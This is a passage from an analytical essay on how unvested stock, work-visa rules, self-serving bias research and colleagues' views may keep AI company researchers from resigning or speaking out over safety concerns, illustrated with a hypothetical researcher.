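People who leave also acquire new stakes in the debate. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI until 2024, later founded AVERI, an organisation that wants independent auditors to check AI companies' safety work. He may well be right that companies shouldn't be left to check their own work, but his organisation now benefits from demand for audits. Even someone with no new job has a reason not to reconsider their decision to leave, because it would be painful to conclude that they gave up a lot of money over a mistake.

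Some of Coxon's claims didn't rely on a forfeit of equity for support. He wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone, and two senior Anthropic researchers publicly agreed while still working there. Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligent AI under control. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried.

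Both men made these statements while Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market, when they presumably had unvested stock and still reported to a manager. Their confirmation is better evidence of what Anthropic's staff believe than Coxon's lost grant is. It also shows that a researcher can say something alarming in public without resigning, at least at that company and at that level of seniority. Neither man's career is much of a guide to what would happen to a junior colleague who tried the same thing.

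### Objections to the people who spoke

Critics have complained that the warnings contain few checkable facts. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the New York Times concerned Microsoft. He said some OpenAI employees believed Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. A Microsoft spokesperson said the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

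Platformer also suggested that confidentiality agreements might have prevented former staff from saying more. This is plausible, since Kokotajlo's agreement remained in force after he left. But an outsider can't tell whether a former employee is withholding damaging facts or doesn't have any, and the fact that someone sacrificed a lot to speak doesn't prove they are withholding something terrible. When the facts are confidential, a regulator or an auditor with access to them can do more to settle the matter than another resignation.

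The prospect of fame may well draw some researchers to resign publicly, but they can't count on it. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within two days, and attention on that scale can lead to speaking invitations, donors or a book contract. Most resignation posts get far less attention, and researchers have to give up the stock before finding out how much theirs will get. Kokotajlo dreaded the publicity. Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether, and told New York Magazine that he had no idea what he would do after resigning and telling people why.

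Many leavers were already rich, so critics can also fairly object to holding them up as moral examples for colleagues with less money. But their wealth isn't a reason to disbelieve them. A researcher with $5 million in vested shares and no need to work is freer to be frank, which is useful to everyone else, though she may still be tempted to soften a warning until she has sold the shares.

### Researchers who stayed because of money

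Public cases can't show how many people stay because of money. Suppose 100 researchers at one company privately conclude that they should leave, and five resign with a public warning. Journalists would report the same five resignations whether the other 95 stayed to collect their stock, heard a convincing counterargument, or found that they could do more good on the inside.

This section also omits people who resigned over safety and kept quiet about it. Before May 2024, most people leaving OpenAI signed an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company or to explain why they couldn't. Some may have left for the same reasons as Kokotajlo. Those who do talk give different reasons. The eight people New York Magazine interviewed included one who worried about losing control of the technology, one who objected to military work, and one who thought research on unemployment would go better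 outside a company.

Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024, only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of human-level AI at OpenAI were still at the company. Kokotajlo described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up". Nearly half of the group left despite their equity, so money clearly doesn't keep everyone. But the count doesn't show what each person forfeited, and some of those who left may have moved to a rival that replaced their stock. Those who stayed may have been satisfied with OpenAI's safety work, or unable to afford to leave.

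Many people who stay do have concerns. Nolan reported that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a July 2026 letter asking for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. That is many times the number who have publicly resigned over safety. The difference doesn't measure how many people stay because of their stock, since someone can want the whole industry to slow down and still think their own resignation would achieve nothing. Others may not sign under their own names. Several OpenAI employees endorsed the June 2024 whistleblower letter anonymously because they feared retaliation.

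The companies could learn more from their own records. If many people resign in the weeks after a vesting date and few in the weeks before, the stock is affecting when they leave. A better test would compare people who joined shortly before a jump in the share price with people who joined shortly after. The earlier group would have much more unvested stock, for reasons that have little to do with their views on safety. If they resigned less often over the next two years, money would be a likely cause. The company would still have to ask those who stayed whether they had ever wanted to leave over safety, and they might not want to say.

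## Work visas and the time limit on leaving

A foreign researcher whose employer sponsors her American visa normally has at most 60 days after the job ends to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country. This can make resigning very hard, even for someone with no stock.

The think tank MacroPolo found that more than 60% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in another country. A foreign first degree doesn't always mean a foreign birthplace, and many of these researchers have since become citizens or permanent residents, who don't need a sponsor. The share who still depend on an employer for their visa is smaller, perhaps much smaller.

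### What happens when the job ends

Pilar, the Spanish safety researcher, could be on either of two common visas. The H-1B is for jobs that require a degree in a particular field. It normally lasts up to six years, and most employers have to enter a yearly lottery to get one for a new worker. The O-1 is for people with a record of extraordinary achievement. It has no lottery and no fixed limit on renewals, but the evidence for an application takes longer to assemble.

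Both visas let her work only for the employer that sponsored her. A federal regulation, which MyAttorneyUSA quotes in full, gives her a grace period of up to 60 days after any "cessation of the employment", so it applies whether she resigns or the company fires her. The count starts after her last day of employment, not on the day she gives notice. If her permission to stay expires sooner, the grace period ends then. She can't work during the grace period, and she can use it only once in each period of authorised stay.

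Immigration officials may also shorten the 60 days or refuse them altogether. They have rarely done so, according to the law firm Seyfarth.

### Three plans, from resignation to day 60

Suppose Pilar has two years left on her H-1B, her last day at work is Friday 15 January 2027, and nobody has started any paperwork before she leaves. Day 60 is 16 March. The timings below are rough and assume that her new employer pays for a decision within 15 working days.

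| | Join a rival company | Join a small safety nonprofit | Write independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The rival's lawyers start on a petition | The nonprofit looks for a lawyer | She has no sponsor |
| Day 14 | The rival files, and she can start work | The nonprofit is still preparing its application | She can write, but not for pay |
| Day 35 | The rival gets a decision | The nonprofit files, and she can start work | She needs to choose another way to stay |
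| Day 56 | She is at work | The nonprofit gets a decision | She is packing, or applying for another status |
| Day 60 | She is at work | She is at work, if the decision was yes | She must have left or applied |

An H-1B worker can usually start a new job as soon as the new employer files its petition, without waiting for approval. *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (Shen, 2026) describes how employers use this rule, known as portability, to hire people during the 60 days. Portability doesn't extend to the O-1. On that visa, Pilar would have to wait for the decision, so she would start around day 35 at the rival or day 56 at the nonprofit.

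Starting early is risky because she has to stop work if the agency refuses the petition. The rival would have more than three weeks to try again after a refusal on day 35, while the nonprofit would have four days after a refusal on day 56. The nonprofit may also be more likely to make a mistake if it has never sponsored anyone before.

A new employer would not need to win the lottery for her, because her present employer's petition already counted towards the yearly limit. Universities, nonprofits affiliated with them and nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the lottery and can file at any time of year, according to the law firm Duane Morris. A safety group that mostly campaigns might not qualify as a research organisation. The exemption matters most to people who have never held an H-1B, such as a colleague on an O-1 or a recent graduate still working on a student visa. If the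 graduate's company keeps losing the lottery, she may have to leave it for a university to stay in the country. Anyone whose first H-1B comes from an exempt employer normally has to win the lottery before moving to a company, so that route into nonprofit work is hard to reverse.

Pilar's visa rules out quitting to write independently in San Francisco, though she could write the same essays in Madrid. Her $4 million in vested shares could support her for decades once she can sell them, and living on savings isn't work, but savings don't give her permission to stay. An unpaid essay during the 60 days is probably safe, while a newsletter with paying subscribers probably counts as work. She could apply to become a visitor, which might give her a few more months without pay. She could also found a company and have it sponsor her, which The Insightful Immigration Blog, written by immigration lawyers,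 suggests to people who have been laid off. The company would need a real job for her that meets the H-1B rules, which is a lot to arrange in 60 days if she only wants to write.

All of this is easier if the next employer files before Pilar resigns. She could wait for approval, hand in her notice and start the new job without using the grace period. By the timings in the table, she would need five weeks to prepare for a move to the rival and eight for the nonprofit. But she couldn't quit on the day her company releases a model she thinks is dangerous, when her resignation might attract the most attention. She would also have to spend those weeks working normally beside people she plans to leave.

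### The proposal to end the grace period

The Department of Homeland Security proposed on 11 September 2026 to abolish the 60-day grace period, and public comments closed on 10 November, according to NoticeWatch's *Eliminating the Discretionary 60-Day Grace Period* (2026). Workers would have to leave as soon as their employment ended, Reuters' *Trump administration proposes ending H-1B grace period after job loss* (2026) reported. The rules were similar before 2017, when a worker was generally out of status the day after the job ended, according to the law firm Manifest Law (2026). The firm expected the proposed change to take at least a few months, and the department does not seem to have issued a final rule yet.

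Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that opposes the change, Shen argued that someone who lost a job would have to apply for visitor status at once, and that the next employer's petition would have to wait until the agency approved that application. The Chamber has an interest in emphasizing the harm because its members want to hire these people, but the sequence Shen describes would usually prevent a small nonprofit from hiring someone in time to keep them in the country.

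Abolishing the 60-day grace period would have little effect on a researcher who lines up her next job before resigning, but it would matter much more to one who is fired. A visa holder already has more reason than an American colleague to fear a dismissal like the disputed ones at OpenAI, because her 60 days would start on a date she didn't choose. Without the grace period, she could lose her job and her right to stay on the same day.

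### Waiting for a green card

Many researchers on work visas are also applying for a green card, which gives permanent residence. If their employer sponsors the application, how much they would lose by resigning depends on how far along it is.

| Stage | If the researcher resigns |
|---|---|
| The employer tests whether a qualified American is available for the job | She loses the work done so far, and a new employer starts again |
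| The government has approved the employer's immigrant petition | She normally keeps her place in the queue, but a new employer repeats both steps |
| Her final application has been pending for less than 180 days | She may lose the application |
| Her final application has been pending for 180 days or more | She can usually move to a similar job without starting again |
| She has the green card | She needs no sponsor |

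The first stage often takes more than a year, a serious problem for someone near the end of her six years on an H-1B. An approved petition lets her extend the visa beyond six years while she queues, and once the petition has been approved for 180 days, her former employer can't take away that right by withdrawing it. A researcher born in India may queue for more than a decade, so she has far more to protect than Pilar.

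The benefit of waiting arrives on particular dates, as it does with a vesting cliff. Someone whose final application has been pending for 150 days can sensibly stay another 30 days and then leave, but a researcher whose employer has only just begun the process could face a wait of several years.

Some researchers can avoid the problem by petitioning for a green card themselves. People with extraordinary ability, or whose work is in the national interest, don't need an employer to sponsor them. Resigning doesn't cancel such a petition, but the petition alone doesn't let them stay or work while they wait.

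### The $100,000 fee

In September 2025 President Trump announced a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions. It did not apply to most people who change jobs inside the country. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the fee covered petitions for workers abroad without a valid H-1B visa, and exempted extensions and changes of status that the immigration agency approved inside the United States. A new employer would ordinarily request an extension for Pilar, so it would not owe the fee.

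The fee could apply if she missed day 60, because the agency would then normally refuse to extend her stay. It could also apply if she went home to write, let her visa expire and later accepted a job at the nonprofit. In Hamid's example the nonprofit paid $200,000 a year, so the fee would add six months' salary to the cost of bringing her back.

Employers do not currently have to pay the $100,000 H-1B visa fee. A judge in Washington upheld the fee in December 2025, but in June 2026 a judge in Massachusetts struck it down as an unlawful tax, in a case brought by 20 states. On 24 July, an appeals court declined to suspend that ruling (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). The ruling applies nationwide, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The government has said it won't collect the fee while the ruling stands (Adams and Reese, *Yet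 Another $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee Update*, 2026).

The government is appealing, and in September Trump extended the order for another year (Pavithran, 2026, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*). His administration has also proposed a permanent fee of $103,265. According to Barnes & Thornburg, it would apply to every petition subject to the yearly limit, even when the worker is already in the country. Pilar would presumably be exempt because she has already been counted toward the limit, but a company hiring a new graduate from an American university would have to pay.

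### The United Kingdom

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. When someone on a UK Skilled Worker visa resigns, the employer has to report it, and the Home Office also normally shortens the visa to 60 days, unless it was due to end sooner. The new employer must hold a sponsor licence, and the researcher can't start until the Home Office approves a new application. The Global Talent visa, for leading or promising researchers, doesn't depend on an employer, so its holder can resign and spend a year writing. A DeepMind researcher who thinks she might want to leave someday has a good reason to apply for it early.

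### How much visas reduce job changes

In *How Restricted is the Job Mobility of Skilled Temporary Work Visa Holders?*, Jennifer Hunt and Bin Xie (2019) used the National Survey of College Graduates, an American government survey, to compare temporary visa holders with similar native-born workers. The two groups chose to change employer at similar rates, but visa holders' job changes jumped when they received permanent residence. From the size of that jump, Hunt and Xie estimated that waiting for permanent residence had reduced visa holders' job changes by about a fifth.

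The result suggests that the green card queue keeps people in their jobs more than the visa does, which fits the rules. It is less reassuring for someone thinking of leaving the industry, because job changes in a study like this include moves to rivals as well as to nonprofits. A visa could therefore stop people from writing independently or starting an organization without much lowering the overall rate of job changes, if most people only wanted another ordinary job. Visa holders may also be unusually willing to change jobs, having already changed countries for work, so equal rates could hide some restriction. The survey also covers graduates in general, and AI researchers probably find a new sponsor more easily than most of them.

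### Options that drop out of view

When Pilar considered resigning, she assumed she would probably have to leave the United States. That is true if she wants to write independently, but probably false if the nonprofit would hire her. She may never find out, because she has no reason to ask the nonprofit about sponsorship if she already believes the answer is no, and she might hesitate to ask the immigration lawyers who work for her employer.

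A work visa limits what a researcher can do, and her beliefs about it may limit her further. After a year of assuming that she can't leave, she may stop comparing her job with the alternatives. She may also put less effort into working out how dangerous her employer's model is, because she doesn't think she can act on the answer, although she could still object to a release. This can happen even if she has no financial reason to believe the model is safe.

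The ease of moving to a rival can also distort Pilar's view. A rival has lawyers ready and can have her at work in two weeks, so when she thinks about leaving, she may think mainly about which frontier company is the most careful, even if her real doubt is about the whole industry. The pressure is stronger on a researcher who resigns with no job arranged. By day 40 she may accept any job that comes with a sponsor, then look for reasons to think well of it.

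The visa can still be a legitimate reason to stay, but Pilar can weigh it properly only if she knows which plans would take away her right to live in the United States, and for how long. She could learn most of this in an hour with an immigration lawyer she pays herself.

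## What research shows about money, belief and staying silent

Pilar's drift from one in five to one in twenty is invented, but in experiments, real people's estimates have often drifted towards the side those people were on. Economists have also used company records to study whether stock delays resignations and whether it keeps employees quiet about fraud. These studies looked at students, auditors and ordinary employees, not AI researchers, and most of the experiments involved only a few dollars.

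### Predicting a judge's award

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of players the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One player took the plaintiff's side and the other the defendant's. Both knew that a real judge had read the same pages and set an award, but not the amount. Each player predicted the award and said what settlement would be fair. The pair then had half an hour to settle. If they couldn't, the judge's award applied and both paid legal fees.

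The players bargained over small amounts of real money, according to lecture notes by the economist David Autor (*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, 2006). The defendant started with $10 and gave the plaintiff $1 for every $10,000 of the settlement. Any player whose prediction came within $5,000 of the judge's award earned an extra $1, so both sides had a reason to predict honestly.

Half of the pairs learned their roles before they read the file. The other half read it and made their predictions first, and learned their roles only just before negotiating. Konow (2005), in *Blind Spots*, gives the results as shares of the $100,000, which convert to these averages:

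| | Roles known before reading | Roles assigned after predicting |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs' prediction | $42,500 | $29,300 |
| Defendants' prediction | $23,900 | $36,200 |
| Plaintiffs' figure minus defendants' | $18,600 | –$6,900 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 13 of 47 | 3 of 47 |

The judge had awarded $30,560. The reversed gap in the last column could easily be chance, since those players didn't yet know which side they would be on. Even with a bonus for accuracy, knowing their role in advance moved each side's predictions by about $9,000, more than a quarter of what people predicted without knowing it.

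Both groups had the same money at stake when they negotiated, but the pairs who had made their predictions before they had a side settled far more often. An estimate formed early therefore seems to hold up fairly well after a person gains a stake in the answer. Pilar never formed an estimate that early, because she already worked for the company when she first read its test results.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) used the same lawsuit with MBA students, who earned money or points towards their grade for accurate predictions. Among the 26 pairs who had no help correcting for bias, the gap was $21,783.

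Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles first again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller. In a Bayesian analysis, the hypothesis of no effect explained the data better than the hypothesis of an effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still called the replication successful, because the result pointed the same way as the original and the self-serving weight that players gave to the legal arguments accounted for all of the difference in settlements. A sceptic could reasonably call it a failure. At the least, the 1995 figures probably overstate how strongly a role affects people in general.

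Other experiments have found large effects. Spamann (2024) had law students argue a mock Supreme Court case on sides chosen at random. After 40 minutes or less with the case, more than half of those representing the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those on the other side. The share among students playing the justices was in between.

The effect can also outlast the role. In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner asked people who had finished acting as prosecutors or defence lawyers to predict a court's ruling. Their predictions still favoured their old side, even though they expected a substantial reward for accuracy. If AI researchers are similar, resigning won't immediately give Pilar a neutral view of her old employer's models.

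### Whether the money causes the bias

Participants in the lawsuit experiment took a side and also had a few dollars at stake, so the results can't show which of the two biased their predictions. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tried to separate the two effects in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*.

In one experiment, 112 paid volunteers were put into groups of four, each made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same packet about a company that was for sale. Each agent advised a client and then wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see. The agents were told to be as impartial as they could, and they earned $3 if their valuation came within $3 million of $14 million, the figure set by eight professors of accounting and finance.

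On average, sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million, and buyers' agents valued it at $9.8 million. As in the lawsuit, paying them for accuracy did not remove the bias.

Agents received either a flat $9, $3 plus a share of their client's gains, or $3 plus up to $10 that the client could award them afterwards. The pay scheme did not significantly affect the private valuations. Even agents on the flat fee, whose pay did not depend on the price, favoured their clients. In a further experiment where every agent received a flat fee, the gap was still $5.2 million.

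Pay had more effect on what agents told their clients, a pattern closer to flattery than to self-deception. Half of the agents on the flat fee endorsed the client's own valuation without changes, compared with 17% of those hoping for future business. When agents in that second group suggested changes, they mostly recommended an even more one-sided figure.

Money may still affect private beliefs. The experiment had only 56 agents across two roles and three pay schemes, or about nine per combination, so it could have missed a fairly large effect. The sums were also tiny. But the flat-fee result does show that people can become biased without any stake in the outcome. Pilar's judgment might lean towards her company even if she sold every share, because she works there. A researcher at a nonprofit that campaigns against the company might likewise lean against it, even though she has no stock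 to protect.

Professionals can be biased this way too. In another experiment, Moore and his co-authors gave five difficult accounting problems to 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The auditors also put values on the disputed items, but the difference between the groups' valuations was too small to rule out chance.

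The cases were hypothetical, and nobody's fee depended on the answer. But the auditors had strong reasons to be careful. They had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice. In real audits, auditors also want to keep the client, which should make the bias stronger.

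People in these experiments knew that their role might affect their valuations, but they underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their private valuations by about $130,000 on average, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. In the flat-fee experiment, 57% of the agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, and only 25% were right. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the real-world version "moral seduction", in which professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Pilar could sincerely say that she has allowed for her stock when she has allowed for only a small part of its effect.

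### Selfishness and self-deception

People who take more than a fair share may know that it is unfair, and Konow designed an experiment in 2000 to find out how often they do. Pairs of participants earned money jointly by preparing letters for a mailing. Both prepared the same number, but one was credited more per letter for no good reason, and that person then divided the earnings. Outsiders with no stake thought an even split was fair and gave almost exactly half to each. The 36 people who were dividing their own earnings kept 59.2%.

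Konow then surprised them with another task, which was to divide the earnings of two strangers whose credits were unequal in the same way. They had nothing to gain from this choice, but they gave 55.8% to the stranger with the higher credit. Konow concluded that about 60% of their unfairness came from self-deception, because they had convinced themselves that whoever had the higher credit deserved more, and that the other 40% was ordinary selfishness. He thought the true share of self-deception was probably higher, because such a simple task leaves little to argue about.

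The split resembles the difference between Pilar staying against her own judgment and Pilar changing her estimate. If the laboratory results apply here, the same person does both at once, and changing the belief is at least as common. The analogy is imperfect because Konow measured beliefs about fairness, which no later event can refute, while a prediction about a model can turn out to be wrong.

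### Stock and the timing of resignations

The evidence that stock delays departures is stronger than the evidence about belief, and it comes from real jobs. In *The Option to Quit*, Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018) used records from many workplaces to track staff turnover after companies made large grants of stock options to ordinary employees. While the options were vesting, annual turnover fell by about 2 percentage points. If a company normally loses 20% of its staff each year and gives options to half of them, that means turnover among option holders falls from 20% to 16%.

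Most of these people had only postponed leaving. In the fourth year, when the options had probably vested, turnover rose enough to reverse 87% of the earlier fall.

Companies choose when to grant options, and might do so when staff would have stayed anyway. Aldatmaz and his co-authors dealt with this by looking at how the stock market had performed since each grant. Turnover fell only where the market had done well, which is when unvested options are worth waiting for, so the options probably caused the fall. A working-paper version, *The Option To Quit*, also reported a larger effect at market leaders, including companies that investors valued highly compared with their assets. Frontier AI companies fit that description. But records of whole workplaces can't show why anyone wanted to leave, and probably few of these employees were deciding whether their work was dangerous.

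In *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options*, Gong, Zhang and Zhou (2026) used data on individual employees, whose vesting dates fell partly at random. Option holders' quit rate rose by 88% to 239% shortly after vesting. If 1% normally quit each month, roughly 2% to 3% would quit in a month just after a vesting date. On average, the options had delayed these departures by three to five months. Only voluntary departures rose, and they rose more among employees with more valuable options.

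An accounting change allowed a similar test on chief executives. Around 2005, new American rules were about to make companies record unvested options as an expense, and many companies avoided this by letting the options vest early. Their executives then had 63% less to forfeit if they left, for reasons that had little to do with anyone's plans to leave. In *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (2018), Torsten Jochem, Tomislav Ladika and Zacharias Sautner found that voluntary departures of chief executives then rose significantly. The test isn't perfect, because a company about to lose its chief executive might have had its own reasons to release the options. Chief executives also have many more outside offers than most employees.

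A delay of three to five months would matter little to most researchers, though it might matter if the company released a dangerous model in the meantime. The delay could be much longer at a company like Hamid's, because these studies mainly measure what happens when options vest and people are free to go. Hamid won't reach that point until 2029, and someone who gets a new grant every year never will. Aldatmaz and his co-authors noted that repeated grants make it harder to measure how many departures are only postponed. An employee with a doubt about safety who postpones leaving four times may end up spending a whole career at the company.

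### Stock and silence about fraud

An employee who reports accounting fraud usually lowers the share price, and so the value of their own options. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) asked whether companies take advantage of this. They studied 663 companies that had faced lawsuits for financial misreporting between 1996 and 2011.

According to Fortune (2017), companies accused of misreporting granted 14% more options during the alleged misreporting than companies not accused, and their grants fell by 32% once the misreporting stopped. Companies that no insider reported had granted 78% more options than companies that whistleblowers exposed.

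The 78% figure compares the number of options, not the number of whistleblowers, so it doesn't mean that options prevent 78% of reports. It also doesn't show that options caused the silence, because fast-growing companies tend to pay in options and may have newer staff who know less about the accounts. In a response in the same journal issue, Sloan (2016) called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects".

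Even if the options did keep people quiet, the records can't show how. Some employees may have known about the fraud and kept quiet to protect their money. Others may have sincerely found aggressive accounting acceptable, as Moore's auditors sometimes did. A regulator could persuade the first group to report by offering a reward or protection, but that wouldn't work on employees who saw nothing to report.

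Owning stock can in principle encourage people to speak up. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out the argument that shareholders do better in the long run if someone stops a fraud early, so an executive with a long-term holding has a reason to report it. If a researcher can't sell her shares for years, a catastrophe caused by her company's model would also be a financial disaster for her. But the harm may fall mostly on other people, and a warning would lower the share price immediately.

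Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied the opposite incentive, money for speaking. They traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17%, more than auditors or the stock market regulator did. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare and 14% in other industries.

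Dyck and his co-authors credited much of that difference to a law that lets people who report fraud against the American government receive part of the money it recovers. Healthcare companies bill the government constantly, so their employees can often use the law. Those bills also leave a paper trail, which may make healthcare fraud easier to prove even without a reward. The study could include only frauds that somebody eventually exposed.

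In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said the employer had fired them, pushed them out or changed their duties because they spoke up. A reward can make up for such losses, but only if there is a provable violation and money to recover. Pilar has neither, because her concern is a legal product that she thinks has a one in five chance of causing serious harm.

### Applying the results to AI risk

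Ambiguous evidence leaves more room for bias. Konow compared the lawsuit experiment with a simpler one by Simon Gächter and Arno Riedl, in which pairs took a quiz and then divided about $18. They read in the instructions that better scorers had traditionally earned twice as much. Winners' and losers' ideas of a fair share differed by only 2.4% of the money, compared with 19.8% in the lawsuit experiment. Konow attributed the difference to the lawsuit's long, debatable case file and the quiz players' clear standard. That explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways, so comparing them doesn't test it cleanly.

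Field evidence points the same way. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed a survey that asked presidents of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which districts they thought comparable to their own for setting salaries. Union presidents listed districts with higher average salaries than board presidents did, and the gap was larger where salaries in neighbouring districts varied more. As Autor pointed out, some presidents may have been choosing comparisons that would help them in the next negotiation instead of reporting what they believed.

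Evidence about AI risk is much more open to interpretation than evidence about a motorcycle accident or a teacher's salary. Pilar can find respectable arguments for either reading of her odd test result, and nobody will tell her the right answer at the end of the session. Even if her estimate of one in five is exactly right, the release has a four-in-five chance of going well, which would make a colleague who said one in a hundred look wiser.

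Researchers have advantages over students with a 27-page file. They know the subject, have years to think about it, and have colleagues who challenge their reasoning. Large holdings don't stop everyone from reaching alarming conclusions, as Evan Hubinger's warning from inside Anthropic shows, though there is no way to know whether his estimate would have been higher without the stock.

It is hard to know how far the lawsuit results apply to AI researchers, because no experimenter has been able to offer participants life-changing sums. A player in the lawsuit could gain or lose at most about $10, while Pilar has $6 million in unvested stock. Konow found that people in simple bargaining games claimed about the same share of $100 as of $10, and concluded that small real stakes work much like large ones. If that held for much larger sums, an employee with $50,000 in stock would be about as biased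 as one with $50 million, and selling most of a holding would do little to reduce the bias. But it may not hold, because $100 doesn't change anyone's life and the games measured what people claimed rather than what they believed.

In the lawsuit, taking a side moved predictions by a little over a quarter. If Pilar's stock had roughly the same proportional effect, her estimate would fall from one in five to about one in seven. That is still above the one in ten at which she had planned to resign, so the bias wouldn't change her decision. A drop to one in twenty would be far larger than anything in the lawsuit, and would take several years of accumulated pressure or perhaps some good arguments.

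A bias of a quarter matters most to people close to their limit. A colleague with the same 10% limit whose unbiased estimate was 13% would arrive at a little over 9% and stay. Everyone whose unbiased estimate was between 10% and about 14% would also stay, without noticing anything dramatic. This calculation loosely compares a probability to a sum of money, and the smaller effect in the 2019 replication would narrow the range.

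### Whether vested wealth makes people independent

The pressures described so far come mainly from what a researcher still stands to gain, but money she already has could make it easier to quit. A researcher who has sold shares and kept $5 million after tax could draw 3% a year, or $150,000, and leave the rest invested. She doesn't need her salary, she can take a job at a nonprofit or no job at all, and her manager can't frighten her much by threatening to fire her. Another million would also improve her life less than the first did, so the same unvested grant should do less to keep her from quitting. On this view, frontier companies have less control over staff they have made rich.

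Wealth makes people more likely to stop working. *The Carnegie Conjecture* (Holtz-Eakin, Joulfaian and Rosen, 1993) used American tax records to study people who had received inheritances. A single person who inherited about $150,000 was roughly four times as likely to leave the labour force as one who inherited less than $25,000. An inheritance is a better test than a stock grant because people receive it whether or not they stay in their jobs, although some heirs will have expected it. But leaving the labour force differs from quitting a job over a principle, and these heirs were not giving up anything like Pilar's grant.

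The vesting studies offer only indirect support. Gong and colleagues found that employees were more likely to quit once their options had vested, especially when the options were valuable. Perhaps the money gave them the freedom to leave. Or perhaps they had wanted to leave for months and were waiting for the options to vest. The evidence on chief executives favours the second explanation, because early vesting had a much larger effect on how much they would lose by leaving than on how rich they were.

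None of this shows that rich employees speak more freely, and vested stock they haven't sold may even discourage them. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* cites a study by Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), which found that unrestricted stock decreased whistleblowing. Like Andrew Ho, an employee with such stock keeps it when she resigns but loses money if investors believe her warning. So vested shares may make it easier for her to leave, but not to criticise the company until she has sold them.

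Comparing richer and less rich researchers at the same company wouldn't isolate the effect of money. The richest usually joined first, so they may have believed in the company more than later recruits did. They are also more senior, and more likely to think they can change its decisions from inside.

Anthropic's lock-up could provide a better test. When staff become free to sell another 35% of their stock after the 2026 results, many will have large amounts of cash for the first time. If former staff can sell on the same terms, that date won't change what anyone would lose by resigning. If resignations or public criticism then rise over the following months by more than they usually do after a vesting date, that would suggest that having cash makes researchers more independent. Anthropic could check its resignation records by the end of 2027.

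## How friends and colleagues affect the decision

In the experiment on company valuations, agents on a flat fee still favoured their own clients. Drake Thomas, who works on training models at Anthropic, thinks something similar happens at AI companies. He owns Anthropic stock and believes it hardly affects his decisions. In a comment on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that the distortions from a person's social and professional surroundings were "vastly larger". He guessed that even the choice between living in Berkeley, where many independent safety groups are based, and living in San Francisco had "easily an order of magnitude more impact" than the stock.

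Thomas also listed the pressures he feels himself, including his social environment, a stable high-status job, a dislike of saying something wrong or hurting people's feelings, and the "inner ring dynamics of being in the know about things".

He based his ranking on introspection, and another commenter objected that people don't notice everything that influences them. The two influences are also hard to separate. If Pilar gave up all her stock, she would still spend her days with people who own plenty of it, and if the stock has made them calmer about the model, their calm will affect her too. A third commenter accepted that friends may distort judgment more than equity does, and concluded that people at these companies should guard against both.

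### What colleagues' opinions are worth

Pilar's three friends on the testing team aren't worried about the new model. They know the subject well, so she should take their views seriously. Suppose she put the chance of serious harm at one in five, or odds of 1 to 4, before she heard their views, and that a good tester is twice as likely to be unworried about a safe model as about a dangerous one. Learning that one friend is unworried should lower her odds to 1 to 8, or about 11%. If all three studied the results separately, their combined views should lower her odds to 1 to 32, or about 3%, far below the 10% at which she planned to resign.

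But if the same talk at a team meeting convinced all three friends, their opinions together should count for little more than one. Pilar's estimate should then be about 11%, which is still above her limit. To know which figure is right, she has to find out how her friends formed their views, which is awkward to ask.

Resignations also change what Pilar hears. If four of ten testers are worried and two of those four resign, the worried share falls from 40% to 25% without anyone changing their mind. Pilar could easily think that her remaining colleagues have become less worried. If she spends her weekends with the two who left, she could get the opposite impression.

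A researcher deciding whether to quit can't easily get a second opinion outside the company, because its test results are usually confidential. Nearly everyone she can discuss the evidence with in detail is a colleague.

### Hearing mostly one side

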